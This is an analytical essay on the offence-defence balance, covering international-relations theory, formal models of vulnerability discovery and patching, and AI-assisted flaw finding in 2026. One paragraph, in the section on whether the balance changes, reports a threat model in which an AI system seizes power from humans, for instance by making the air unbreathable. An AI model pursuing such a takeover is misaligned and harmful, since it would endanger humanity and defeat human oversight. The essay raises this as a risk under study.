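The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones proposed in 1995 to measure the offence-defence balance by how much an attacker has to invest, relative to the defender, to win. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, quote his example: if a state needs $3 million of forces to defeat a state that has invested $1 million and stays on the defensive, the balance is 3:1.

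Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offence-defence balance in 1998 as the cost of the forces that an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces that the defender has deployed. Their ratio can change with the amount that the defender has deployed, whereas Lynn-Jones's ratio is a single fixed number. Under Lynn-Jones's definition, if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender's $1 million, it must need $6 million to beat $2 million.

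In the same year, Stephen Van Evera suggested measuring the balance by the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. The analyst holds resources equal and estimates the likely result, rather than estimating the cost of a fixed result.

Garfinkel and Dafoe offer a general form that covers all three:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and S measures how well the attack goes. E[S] is the success that the attacker can expect on average. F is a contest success function, a formula that gives E[S] for any pair of investments. Success could be something short of outright victory, such as the area of land captured or the number of computers disabled. Investments can be measured in money, in military units or in what each side gives up to make them. Money is the easiest to count, but the same sum can be a much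 greater sacrifice for one state than for another.

From this function, Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures of the balance. For *ratio-for-success*, the analyst chooses a level of success, S*, finds the smallest investment with which the attacker could expect it, and divides the defender's investment by that amount:

ratio-for-success = D ÷ min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

A higher value means an easier attack. The older ratios have the attacker's cost on top, so Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third. For *success-from-a-ratio*, the analyst chooses how many times the attacker's investment the defender spends, R*, and calculates how well the attack should go:

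success-from-a-ratio = F(D/R*, D)

Suppose that an attack's chance of success is A/(A + 3D), a formula made up for illustration, and that the defender spends $1 million. The attacker needs to spend $3 million for a 50 per cent chance of success, because 3/(3 + 3) is one half. The ratio-for-success at 50 per cent is therefore one third. If the attacker spends only $1 million, the chance of success is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent, which is the success-from-a-ratio when R* is 1. Both figures describe the same contest, so quoting only one can make the attacker's position sound better or worse.

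With this formula, doubling both sides' spending doesn't change the attacker's chance of success, but in other contests it can. If an attacker had to spend $10 million to beat a defender who spent $2 million half the time, the ratio-for-success would have fallen from one third to one fifth, even though no one had invented a new weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe's own models are about shifts of this kind.

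Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to say *an* offence-defence balance rather than *the* balance, because each one exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. A criminal who wants to lock any hospital's files can try thousands of hospitals until one turns out to have outdated software. Switching off a particular hospital's backup generator on a chosen night is much harder, even with the same tools. The claim that "cyberspace favours the attacker" leaves out the objective, method and actors, so nobody can test it as it stands.

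They also leave out Jervis's question about timing, following Glaser and Kaufmann, who treated the advantage of striking first as a separate concept. This makes the balance easier to measure, but the resulting figure does not directly indicate how dangerous a crisis would be.

### Objections to the concept

Jack Levy reviewed the literature in 1984 and complained that scholars meant different things by the offence-defence balance. Some meant the ease of conquest, while others meant the features of particular weapons, the resources an attacker needs, or the benefit of striking first. A claim about war may be true in one of these senses and false in another, and Levy doubted that such a loose concept was very useful. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe note in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that scholars still disagree about whether the balance includes military doctrine and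 geography or only technology, and whether it applies to whole wars or to single campaigns.

Writing down a contest success function answers part of Levy's complaint, because the analyst has to choose a meaning for the balance, but it does not prevent circular reasoning. Bressler and colleagues include everything that helps attackers or defenders, such as nationalism and psychology, except the level of arms. That is reasonable in a mathematical model, where the balance is a number that the modeller varies. But a historian who used such a broad definition could explain any conquest afterwards by saying that the balance must have favoured the attacker.

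Keir Lieber avoided this problem by looking at technology alone. *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) examined innovations such as railways and tanks, which should have favoured attackers by making armies more mobile, and argued that the supposed technological balance was a poor guide both to who won and to when leaders chose to fight. Blagden's *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021) defends a more modest role for the balance, arguing that technology and geography together affect whether a state can achieve its political aims by force, and therefore whether others can deter it. But Blagden does not share Jervis's hope that distinguishability offers a way out of the dilemma, because aggressors have good reason to hide their intentions until they are ready to use existing technology offensively.

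Stephen Biddle objects that how armies use their weapons matters more than the weapons themselves. Troops who disperse and use cover can survive fire that would destroy troops advancing in the open, and a defender who keeps reserves behind the front can give ground and then counterattack. Bressler and colleagues similarly point out that Nazi Germany grouped its tanks in independent divisions that raced ahead to encircle the enemy, whereas tanks spread among infantry divisions could move only at the speed of the infantry.

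Glaser and Kaufmann's answer was to measure the balance as if both sides used their forces as well as they could. This separates the effect of a technology from the mistakes of particular generals. But a government assessing its own safety has to plan for the army it has. When skill varies greatly between armies, Biddle's objection is strong, and nobody can work out the balance from a description of the technology alone.

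### What leaders believed in 1914

Leaders can also misjudge the balance, and may go to war as a result. Bismarck's wars in the 1860s and 1870s were quick and decisive, with few losses, and European governments expected the next war to be similar. According to Jervis, they therefore signed up allies in advance, because they thought there would be no time to find any once the fighting started, and reacted sharply to each other's military spending. Most leaders thought their losses in a war would be small. When one seemed likely, each side believed that moving first would let it disrupt the other's mobilisation.

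Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage in the First World War, but Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive* describes how, before the war, armies glorified attack and civilian leaders and the public assumed it had the advantage. Jervis thinks that if the governments had known defence was stronger, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of across the border, and Europe could have been in his doubly stable world.

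Nobody can test this, but the navies of 1914 provide a useful comparison. Naval leaders knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made it very dangerous to attack a fleet in its base, so at the start of the war each navy prepared to defend itself. The same governments, in the same crisis, acted much less hastily at sea than on land. But beliefs about the offensive cannot be the whole explanation. Jervis concedes that his theory does not easily explain why the same powers had avoided war in several earlier crises, and he attributes much of the responsibility to Germany's badly chosen policies.

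Britain and France then drew the opposite lesson and overestimated defence. During the 1930s this made them less willing to respond strongly to German rearmament, while Germany looked for ways to break the stalemate everyone expected. But Bressler and colleagues think governments have more often overestimated attack. They cite invasions that were supposed to be quick but turned into years of attrition, including Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592, Germany's of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's of Iran in 1980.

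An analyst who wants to predict wars therefore has to know both the actual balance and what leaders believe it to be. Beliefs may matter less for cyberattacks. In a comment on an essay about the balance by the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, Matthew Rendall points out that a failed cyberattack harms the attacker much less than a failed invasion does, so an attacker can try one to see whether it works.

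### What Stuxnet cost

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton estimated what each side had spent and concluded that the operation very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. Her finding challenges the common view that Stuxnet proved computer attacks are a cheap way to do serious harm.

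The attack was unusually demanding because it required detailed knowledge of the plant's industrial equipment, a way to get the program into a site that was not connected to the internet, and code that would damage the centrifuges without being detected. By Jervis's dollar-for-dollar test, the defender had the advantage. However, Slayton estimated that both sides valued what was at stake at roughly a hundred times what they spent, so their leaders probably paid little attention to the cost. She therefore defines the balance by the value of an operation to each side minus its cost, rather than by cost alone.

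Slayton argues that the balance in computer security depends mainly on skill and organisation. Attackers often succeed because defenders manage their systems badly and because the attackers' goals are simpler. The firewall break-ins of early 2026 fit this description well. On her account, an organisation could shift the balance in its favour by managing its equipment better, without any new technology.

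Stuxnet was a secret operation, so any estimate of its cost is uncertain. It is also a single case, and it provides little evidence about ordinary crime, since a thief can copy a customer database without understanding centrifuges. If Slayton is right about skill, though, AI systems that supply it could shift the balance a great deal, and the direction would depend on which side had less of it.

### Whether the balance ever changes much

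In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) doubts that new technologies often upset the balance. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, yet biological attacks have not become noticeably more common. His main evidence is a graph of deaths in war as a share of the world's population between 1400 and 2013. The rate varies a lot from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

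Tabarrok tentatively suggests that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore both helps and endangers the same people, and may leave their relative power largely unchanged. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different needs strong evidence.

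*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (O'Keefe, 2024) replies that deaths do not measure the balance. A balance holds between particular opponents, whereas the graph covers the whole world. Deaths also do not move in a consistent direction with the balance, because stronger attack should bring more wars, but stronger defence can make wars longer and bloodier, as it did in the First World War. O'Keefe thinks changes in territory would be a better sign. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1 per cent.

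This objection seems right. Death rates also depend on medicine, on how many countries join a war and on how people adapt. If burglars get better tools and householders buy better locks, the number of burglaries may stay the same even though householders spend more on locks. The historians whom Jervis quotes also provide direct evidence that the balance changes, describing shifts that lasted for generations. The fortresses of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries became too strong for the weapons of the time, firearms had made old walls almost useless by about 1500, and better defences restored much of the defenders' advantage after about 1660.

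O'Keefe adds that a long-run average is little comfort to people who are conquered while attackers have a temporary advantage, since even a short period in which attack is dominant can be enough to eliminate a society permanently. O'Keefe's main concern is an AI system that tries to seize power from humans. Such a system might not need to defend itself against its own weapons. For example, if it made the air unbreathable, humans would have to live in sealed buildings while the machines kept operating.

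The worst wars on the graph have also become deadlier. It shows no conflicts that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 before 1600, but several in each later century. One reader of O'Keefe's reply suggests a different explanation: wars now involve more of the world at once. By this reader's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the local population, but it barely affected the global death rate. That weakens the case that weapons are to blame, though the next large war could still be very deadly.

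Tabarrok's evidence counts against the simple prediction that every major military invention leads to more deaths, but it is least persuasive for the attackers biologists worry about. As the computer scientist Wei Dai commented on the essay, a person who wants to destroy the world with an engineered virus has nothing to defend, so Tabarrok's explanation for stability does not apply.

### Why the worst balance may be in the middle

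Most of these authors assume that states are worse off the more the balance favours attack. Bressler and colleagues dispute this with a model of two equal states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. They find a U-shaped relationship, with welfare highest when defence has a large advantage, lowest when the balance is roughly even or somewhat favours attack, and higher again when attack has a very large advantage.

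An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that each of two states produces 100 units a year. If defence is very strong, each might deter the other by spending 5 units on arms, which leaves it with 95. As attack becomes easier, each has to spend more on deterrence. If each has to spend 40, it keeps only 60, and this peace can last indefinitely. If attack is overwhelming, arms no longer deter it and one state conquers the other. The winner then has 200 units a year, less perhaps 20 for the cost of the war, and no rival to arm against, while the loser has nothing. Before the war, each state has an even chance of winning, so it can expect 90 units on average.

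War itself also uses fewer resources when attack is very strong, for two reasons. First, being the attacker then matters more than having the larger army, so states put less into the war. They put in the most when attack and defence are evenly matched, because extra soldiers improve their chances most then. Second, wars tend to end in a few operations instead of settling into a stalemate.

Bressler and colleagues see this pattern in Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century because none could conquer and hold much territory. At the end of the sixteenth century, new weapons and better organisation allowed three successive leaders to unite the country, and more than 250 years of peace followed. China's Warring States period ended similarly, with a nine-year campaign of conquest.

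They advise caution about the result. A strong defence is still best, states can unite by agreement instead of by conquest, and leaders who expect a short war are often wrong. The result also depends on how much the winner gains. In the example above, if conquered land were worth only a quarter as much to the winner as to its previous owners, the average would fall from 90 to 52.5, which is worse than the expensive peace. Averaging over winners and losers is also an odd way to measure welfare when the loser ceases to exist.

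The upward part of the curve depends on the victor taking over the loser's resources and ending the rivalry. Someone who releases a virus or wipes a hospital's computers gains no territory and leaves the next attacker just as free to try, so making such attacks easier has no comparable benefit.

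## What happens when attackers and defenders both grow stronger

A tool that makes it easier to attack a hospital's computers often makes them easier to protect too, because the hospital's software suppliers can use the same tool. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that these two effects often do not cancel out. In their models, growth on both sides helps the attacker while both are weak and helps the defender once both are strong, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

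The pattern concerns larger numbers of existing weapons, not new kinds of weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, illustrate the difference with the dreadnought battleship. The first dreadnoughts were a new kind of weapon, whereas the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them only increased their number. The effects of a new weapon are hard to predict because armies learn how to use it partly by trial and error. Growth in numbers may have more regular effects. AI could cause such growth by greatly increasing the number of drones an army can use or software flaws a hacker can find.

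### Ten flaws

Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker puts effort A into looking for them and the defender puts in effort D, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. S is the number of zero-days that the attacker ends up with, meaning flaws that only the attacker has found. The contest success function is then:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N. The rest is the share of flaws the defender has missed. If the defender has found three of ten flaws, each flaw the attacker finds has a seven in ten chance of being a zero-day.

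With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Attacker's expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe explain the curve by two forces. At first, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort mostly gives the attacker more flaws that the defender has missed (gap exploitation). But the number of flaws is limited, and eventually the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker alone (defensive saturation).

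The effort an attacker needs, as a share of the defender's, follows a similar course. By the same formula, to find one zero-day on average, an attacker needs 1.25 units of effort against a defender who uses 2, or 63 per cent of the defender's effort. Against a defender who uses 5, the attacker needs 2 units, or 40 per cent. Against a defender who uses 8, the attacker needs 5 units, or 63 per cent again, and against one who uses more than 9, no amount of effort is enough.

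A better tool can therefore have opposite effects in different programs. If it doubles both sides' effort from 2 to 4, the attacker's expected number of zero-days rises from 1.6 to 2.4, but if it doubles their effort from 5 to 10, that number falls to zero.

### The same curve on a battlefield

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of an invasion. An attacker wants to break through a border with ten possible crossing points. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker can mass its troops at a few points, but only up to a limit, because soldiers packed too closely get in each other's way and make an easy target for artillery. The defender's troops have the advantage of cover, so the attacker must outnumber them wherever it hopes to break through.

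Suppose the attacker needs twice as many troops as the defender to break through at any point, and let one unit be the most troops that can usefully fight at one point. If each side has 2 units, the attacker sends 1 unit to each of two points and meets 0.2 units of defenders at each. It loses 0.4 units at each point, so 1.2 units get through in total. With 4 units on each side, the attacker can strike at four points, but each is better defended and only 0.8 units get through. With 5 units on each side, no attackers get through.

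In 1940, Germany avoided France's Maginot Line, fortifications that did not extend along the Belgian border. Cost was one reason for the gap, so if both countries had spent twice as much, France might have been better off. Before invading Normandy in 1944, the Allies deceived the German army into spreading itself over many possible landing places. One of the Allies' beaches still became congested, which suggests that extra Allied troops would have been of limited use there, while extra German troops could have guarded more of the coast. Neither case tests the model, because we can't observe how the war would have gone with larger armies.

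Garfinkel and Dafoe use the two models to derive four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. First, a point that the defender covers fully must be nearly safe. Second, the defender must be able to cover every point if it invests enough. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to find a poorly covered point. Fourth, the attack as a whole must succeed if it succeeds at any point, and fail otherwise. The second condition is often the doubtful one.

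### When finding a flaw does not close it

For simplicity, the software model assumes that each side finds flaws independently of the other, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each unit of effort is as productive as the last until no flaws remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern still holds if the two sides' discoveries overlap or if flaws become harder to find.

Their formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. This was not true of Copy Fail, which attackers were using a month after a repair existed. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not work out what happens if the defender repairs only some of the flaws it finds, but their formula needs only a small change. Let p be the share of found flaws that the defender actually patches. For effort up to N on each side, the formula becomes:

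E[S] = A × (N − pD) / N

S now counts every flaw that the attacker can use, including those that the defender knows about but has not patched. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect this many:

| Effort on each side | All found flaws patched | 80% patched | 50% patched | 20% patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
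| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

When both sides put in equal effort, the attacker's yield rises until effort reaches N/(2p) and then falls. If the defender patches half or fewer of the flaws it finds (p ≤ 1/2), this turning point is at or beyond N, where there are no more flaws to find, so the attacker's yield never falls as effort grows. For example, a defender who finds all ten flaws but patches only half leaves five open.

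A constant share may be too optimistic, because a tool that finds flaws faster does not necessarily give maintainers more time to repair them. Suppose they can patch only three flaws in the period, however many they find. The attacker's expected yield is then 3.5 at effort 5, 5.6 at effort 8 and 7 at effort 10. Once maintainers have as much work as they can handle, better search tools help only the attacker. The share of discovered flaws that defenders patch therefore matters as much as the number they discover.

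### How often two people find the same flaw

Long before AI could find software flaws, some security researchers doubted that finding them helped defenders much. In 2004, Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that there was little evidence of a benefit. His data could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, which would suggest that the supply had hardly shrunk. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, N might be so large that the defender's effort removes almost none of the flaws an attacker could find.

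Rescorla also pointed out that announcing a flaw has a cost. The announcement tells attackers about it, and many machines stay unpatched for months. If the finder says nothing, there may be no attacks at all, unless someone malicious finds the same flaw. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, followed by public ones when the flaw becomes known. Let C₁ be the cost of the secret attacks, C₂ the cost of the public ones, and r the chance of rediscovery. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if:

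r × (C₁ + C₂) > C₂

Suppose, with invented figures, that the public attacks would cost $10 million and the secret ones $5 million. Disclosure then lowers the expected cost only if the chance of rediscovery is above two thirds. The threshold is lower if users install patches quickly, because the public attacks then do less damage.

The best-known estimate of this chance comes from Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study for the RAND Corporation. They used a private collection of zero-days from 2002 to 2016. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had discovered only 0.87 per cent of a given stockpile after 90 days, about 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years. The average zero-day lasted 6.9 years before it became public. Under Rescorla's inequality, disclosure is better at a 5.7 per cent chance of rediscovery only if the secret attacks would do more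 than 16 times as much damage as the public ones. At 40 per cent, the threshold falls to one and a half times as much.

These figures are weaker than they look. The security blogger hboeck accepts the estimate of how long the flaws lasted but not the rate of rediscovery, because nobody can calculate that rate without knowing every zero-day that anyone has found. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the collection was small and perhaps unusual. The study also measured how often zero-days became public, whereas critics of secrecy worry about hostile governments that find the same flaw and keep it secret.

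Other data suggest more overlap. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) gave a higher estimate than RAND's. Naked Security reported that researchers had rediscovered 2 per cent of the flaws in Google's Chrome browser in 2009 and 19.1 per cent in 2016. Some evidence also suggests that the supply of flaws can shrink. Ozment, a Cambridge researcher, found that people reported fewer flaws over time in the old code of the OpenBSD operating system. A later analysis with more data confirmed the decline, but found that it began later and was slower than he first thought.

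All these estimates predate the recent AI tools, and they cover different programs and periods. But if rediscovery roughly indicates what share of the flaws an attacker finds are also found by defenders, both sides started well before the point on Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve where the attacker's yield begins to fall. With equal effort, that point comes when defenders have found half of all the flaws. Growth on both sides could therefore favour attackers for quite a while.

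### What shared AI tools could change

AI might shorten that period, because attackers and defenders who use the same tool may find much the same flaws. Human researchers' findings overlap less, since they have different specialities and look in different parts of a program. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that more overlap would favour the defender.

Suppose again that a program has ten flaws and each side finds two. If their searches are independent, the attacker ends up with 1.6 zero-days on average. If both use a tool that always finds the same two flaws first, the attacker has none, even though the defender has missed eight of the ten flaws. In that case, defenders can miss most of the flaws in a program as long as they find the ones that attackers' tools would find and patch them in time.

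In autumn 2026, several security teams independently found some of the same nginx flaws within weeks, which suggests that such overlap is already common in some software. But those teams wanted to report what they found, whereas an attacker can deliberately search differently, for example by altering a model or using one that defenders don't have. An attacker who gets a new model first can also exploit the flaws it finds before anyone else runs the same search. Overlap also doesn't help when both sides know about a flaw and nobody has patched it.

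In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated search was ambiguous, since scaling favoured attackers and overlap might favour defenders. In the long run, they expected defenders to win decisively if their tools could find a large majority of a system's flaws faster than programmers added new ones.

### New flaws and repair queues

Models from 2026 include new flaws and limited time for repairs, which the simple formula leaves out. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) describes an organisation whose programmers keep introducing flaws. Each discovered flaw joins a queue, which stays under control only if, over the long run, flaws enter it more slowly than staff can repair them.

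AI can overload the queue of flaws awaiting repair in two ways. It can quickly uncover flaws that have built up over decades, creating a large but temporary backlog. It also finds new flaws soon after programmers introduce them, creating a permanent flow of work. Suppose an AI tool uncovers 600 old flaws in a company's software, new code adds 20 a month and staff can repair 30 a month. The backlog shrinks by only 10 flaws a month, so clearing it will take five years. In the meantime, attackers with similar tools can find the same flaws.

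Faghani proves that, for a given backlog, an intrusion spreading between connected systems dies out if staff contain it faster than it spreads, and that a larger backlog makes it easier for the intrusion to keep spreading. The proof holds only if the backlog changes slowly compared with the intrusion.

Faghani's other results come from simulations of 260 connected systems with made-up data. As AI found flaws up to ten times faster, backlogs grew and more of the network fell to attackers. Faghani compared two remedies when discovery was eight times faster. Doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.657, weakening the connections between systems by 60 per cent gave 0.828, and doing both gave 0.623. Faster repair worked much better than weakening connections in this simulated network, which had a few highly connected hubs, although Faghani's abstract suggests that separating systems can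 work better in such networks.

In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) also model a repair queue, but they let the number of attackers grow while a flaw remains open. Each attacker who uses the flaw attracts others, as might happen when people share a working exploit. The expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the defenders' spare repair capacity. Spare repair capacity is the rate at which defenders can patch flaws minus the rate at which new flaws arrive.

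If attackers grow faster than either rate, the average becomes infinite, even though most flaws are patched fairly soon. A few stay open for a very long time, and attacks on those few grow so fast that they dominate the average.

Cosandal and colleagues prove this result and also prove that a defender with a fixed budget should make discovery and spare repair capacity equally fast. They then apply their formula to an example in which attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and spare repair capacity is 0.20. The formula gives an average of 34 attacks per flaw. AI then doubles the rate at which attackers attract others and the rates at which defenders discover and patch flaws. Spare repair capacity rises to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55, so the expected number of attacks becomes infinite.

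This result depends on which rates double. The attackers' growth rate is the rate at which they attract others, 0.40, minus the rate at which each finishes an attack and leaves, 0.25. Cosandal and colleagues double only the first rate, so the growth rate more than triples, from 0.15 to 0.55. If attackers also finish and leave twice as fast, their growth rate is only 0.30, and the same formula gives about 7 attacks per flaw, far fewer than before.

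The result also depends on attackers never losing interest. In a second model by Cosandal and colleagues, each attacker attracts fewer others as time passes, and the average stays finite. Older evidence fits this second model better. Rescorla cites Browne and others, who found that total attacks on a flaw grew roughly as the square root of the time since its disclosure, much slower than the explosive growth in the first model. AI agents might behave differently from the human attackers of that time, but nobody has shown that they do.

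### A defender who invests first

In all these models, each side's effort is given. But real attackers can look at a target's defences and decide whether it is worth attacking. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies a defender who invests first and an attacker who responds. The paper is about AI systems, which people can attack with carefully worded inputs, rather than software in general.

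The defender chooses a rate m at which it finds and closes weaknesses before an attack, and a rate μ at which it repairs the system after one. The attacker gains v for each unit of time that the system stays open to it. Each unit of the attacker's effort costs c and finds weaknesses at rate r. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the attacker gives up when:

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

The two rates on the left multiply because they discourage the attacker in different ways. Faster discovery makes an attack less likely to succeed, and faster repair makes a successful attack less valuable.

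In Majumdar and Chavan's basic example, m, μ, r and c are all 1 and v is 4, and the attacker succeeds half of the time. If AI doubles both of the defender's rates and the attacker's search speed, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 29 per cent by their formula. The defender gains because AI improves two steps of the defence and only one of the attack. If AI also halves the cost of the attacker's effort, the chance returns to 50 per cent. So knowing that AI makes both sides "twice as strong" is not enough to predict who gains.

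Deterring attacks may also leave the defender worse off than accepting some successful ones. The example's numbers are illustrative, and Majumdar and Chavan's simulations test the mathematics rather than how real attackers behave.

They also prove that defensive saturation, in which the defender has closed every possible attack, will eventually occur if the number of attacks is finite, each open one has some minimum chance of discovery in each round of testing, and repairs work and last. With 100 possible attacks and at least a 10 per cent chance of discovering each one per round, 93 rounds are enough to be 99 per cent sure of closing them all. But if the system keeps changing so that new attacks become possible, the defender may eventually close each particular attack and still have others open at any given time. Repairs to AI systems also do not always last, because later training can weaken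 earlier safeguards.

### Missiles and drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe do not expect every kind of weapon to follow the pattern. Their counterexample is a warship that defends itself against missiles by firing interceptors at them. If the attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, spread evenly among them, the expected number of hits is:

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose that an interceptor has a 70 per cent chance (P) of destroying its target, that a missile has a 100 per cent chance (Q) of hitting the ship if nothing stops it, and that the defender fires two interceptors at each missile. If the attacker fires 10 missiles, 9 per cent get through on average, which is 0.9 hits. If both sides fire ten times as many, 9 per cent still get through, but the ship now takes 9 hits on average, and a few may be enough to sink it.

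Software defenders can eventually find every flaw, but the ship would need to launch interceptors so densely that no missile could pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, since the interceptors would get in each other's way and might destroy one another. A ship can also carry and launch only a limited number of them.

Defensive drones might do better against a swarm of attacking drones. They can hover over one area, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain. Until defenders could do this, larger swarms would probably help attackers.

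These models count weapons rather than money, so they leave out a major reason why cheap drones worry armies. Suppose, again with invented prices, that an attacking drone costs $20,000 and the defender shoots it down with a $1 million missile. By Jervis's dollar-for-dollar test, the attacker has a 50-to-1 advantage even if the missile never misses. If the defender instead uses $5,000 interceptor drones that hit half the time, it needs two on average to stop each attacking drone. That costs $10,000, so the advantage moves to the defender.

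Cheap interceptors can therefore help a defender even if it never has enough to cover the whole sky. If each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of success, firing two at each attacking drone lets through an average of 25 drones out of 100, and firing four lets through about 6. The result changes with the number of interceptors per attacking drone, which depends on how cheaply and quickly each side can replace its losses.

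## Whether AI favours attack or defence in software security

When AI helps both attackers and defenders find more flaws in software, the result depends largely on how many of those flaws defenders patch, and how soon. After a defender finds a flaw, someone has to check that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who have to write a patch. Everyone who runs the software then has to install it. An attacker needs only a working exploit and a machine without the patch.

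### Finding flaws

AI has helped both attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities faster, but most of the evidence comes from defenders, because attackers rarely publish what they find. Project Glasswing is the largest source. In April 2026 Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. In June its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, from industries including power, water and healthcare.

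The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a slightly earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

Later totals are much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Only 33 organisations supplied data for that total, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, but outsiders cannot check either figure.

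Attackers have also begun to use AI. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first time the company had caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI's help. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first.

Defenders probably gained more than attackers from faster discovery of vulnerabilities in 2026, because they received the most capable model first and could search code that outsiders can't see. This is hard to confirm, because an attacker who finds a zero-day has good reason to keep it secret.

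### Checking that flaws are real

Anthropic has also used its models to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the suspected flaws and write reports on the real ones. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), the models had found 37,966 suspected flaws by 2 November. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those.

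The 94 per cent figure doesn't measure how many of all the candidates are dangerous. The firms had reviewed only about one in six, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious. The confirmed flaws also include some that other people had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code hardly ever runs. Reviewers disagreed with the model more often about how severe a flaw was than about whether it was real. In May they had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and 90.6 per cent were real but only 62.4 per cent were that serious.

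Human reviewers could not keep up with the models. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. The results can be poor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looks at 34 published reports that Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and had yet to assess the other nine.

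Attackers can check their results more easily than defenders can. They can run an exploit against their own copy of a program, and a false alarm wastes little more than computing time. They can also stop once they have one usable flaw, whereas a maintainer has to read every report in case it is serious. Defenders even have to check exploits that turn out not to work. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that after the makers of PHP, a common language for websites, patched two flaws in October, hundreds of non-functional exploits appeared online, and security researchers had to examine each one. So AI currently seems to help attackers more than defenders with validation.

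### Writing the patch

Repair is the slowest part of Anthropic's open-source work. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, which can be compared with those for November:

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
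| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Both shares understate how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix, because many of the reports were recent. Anthropic usually gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details of a flaw, and in May most of that time remained.

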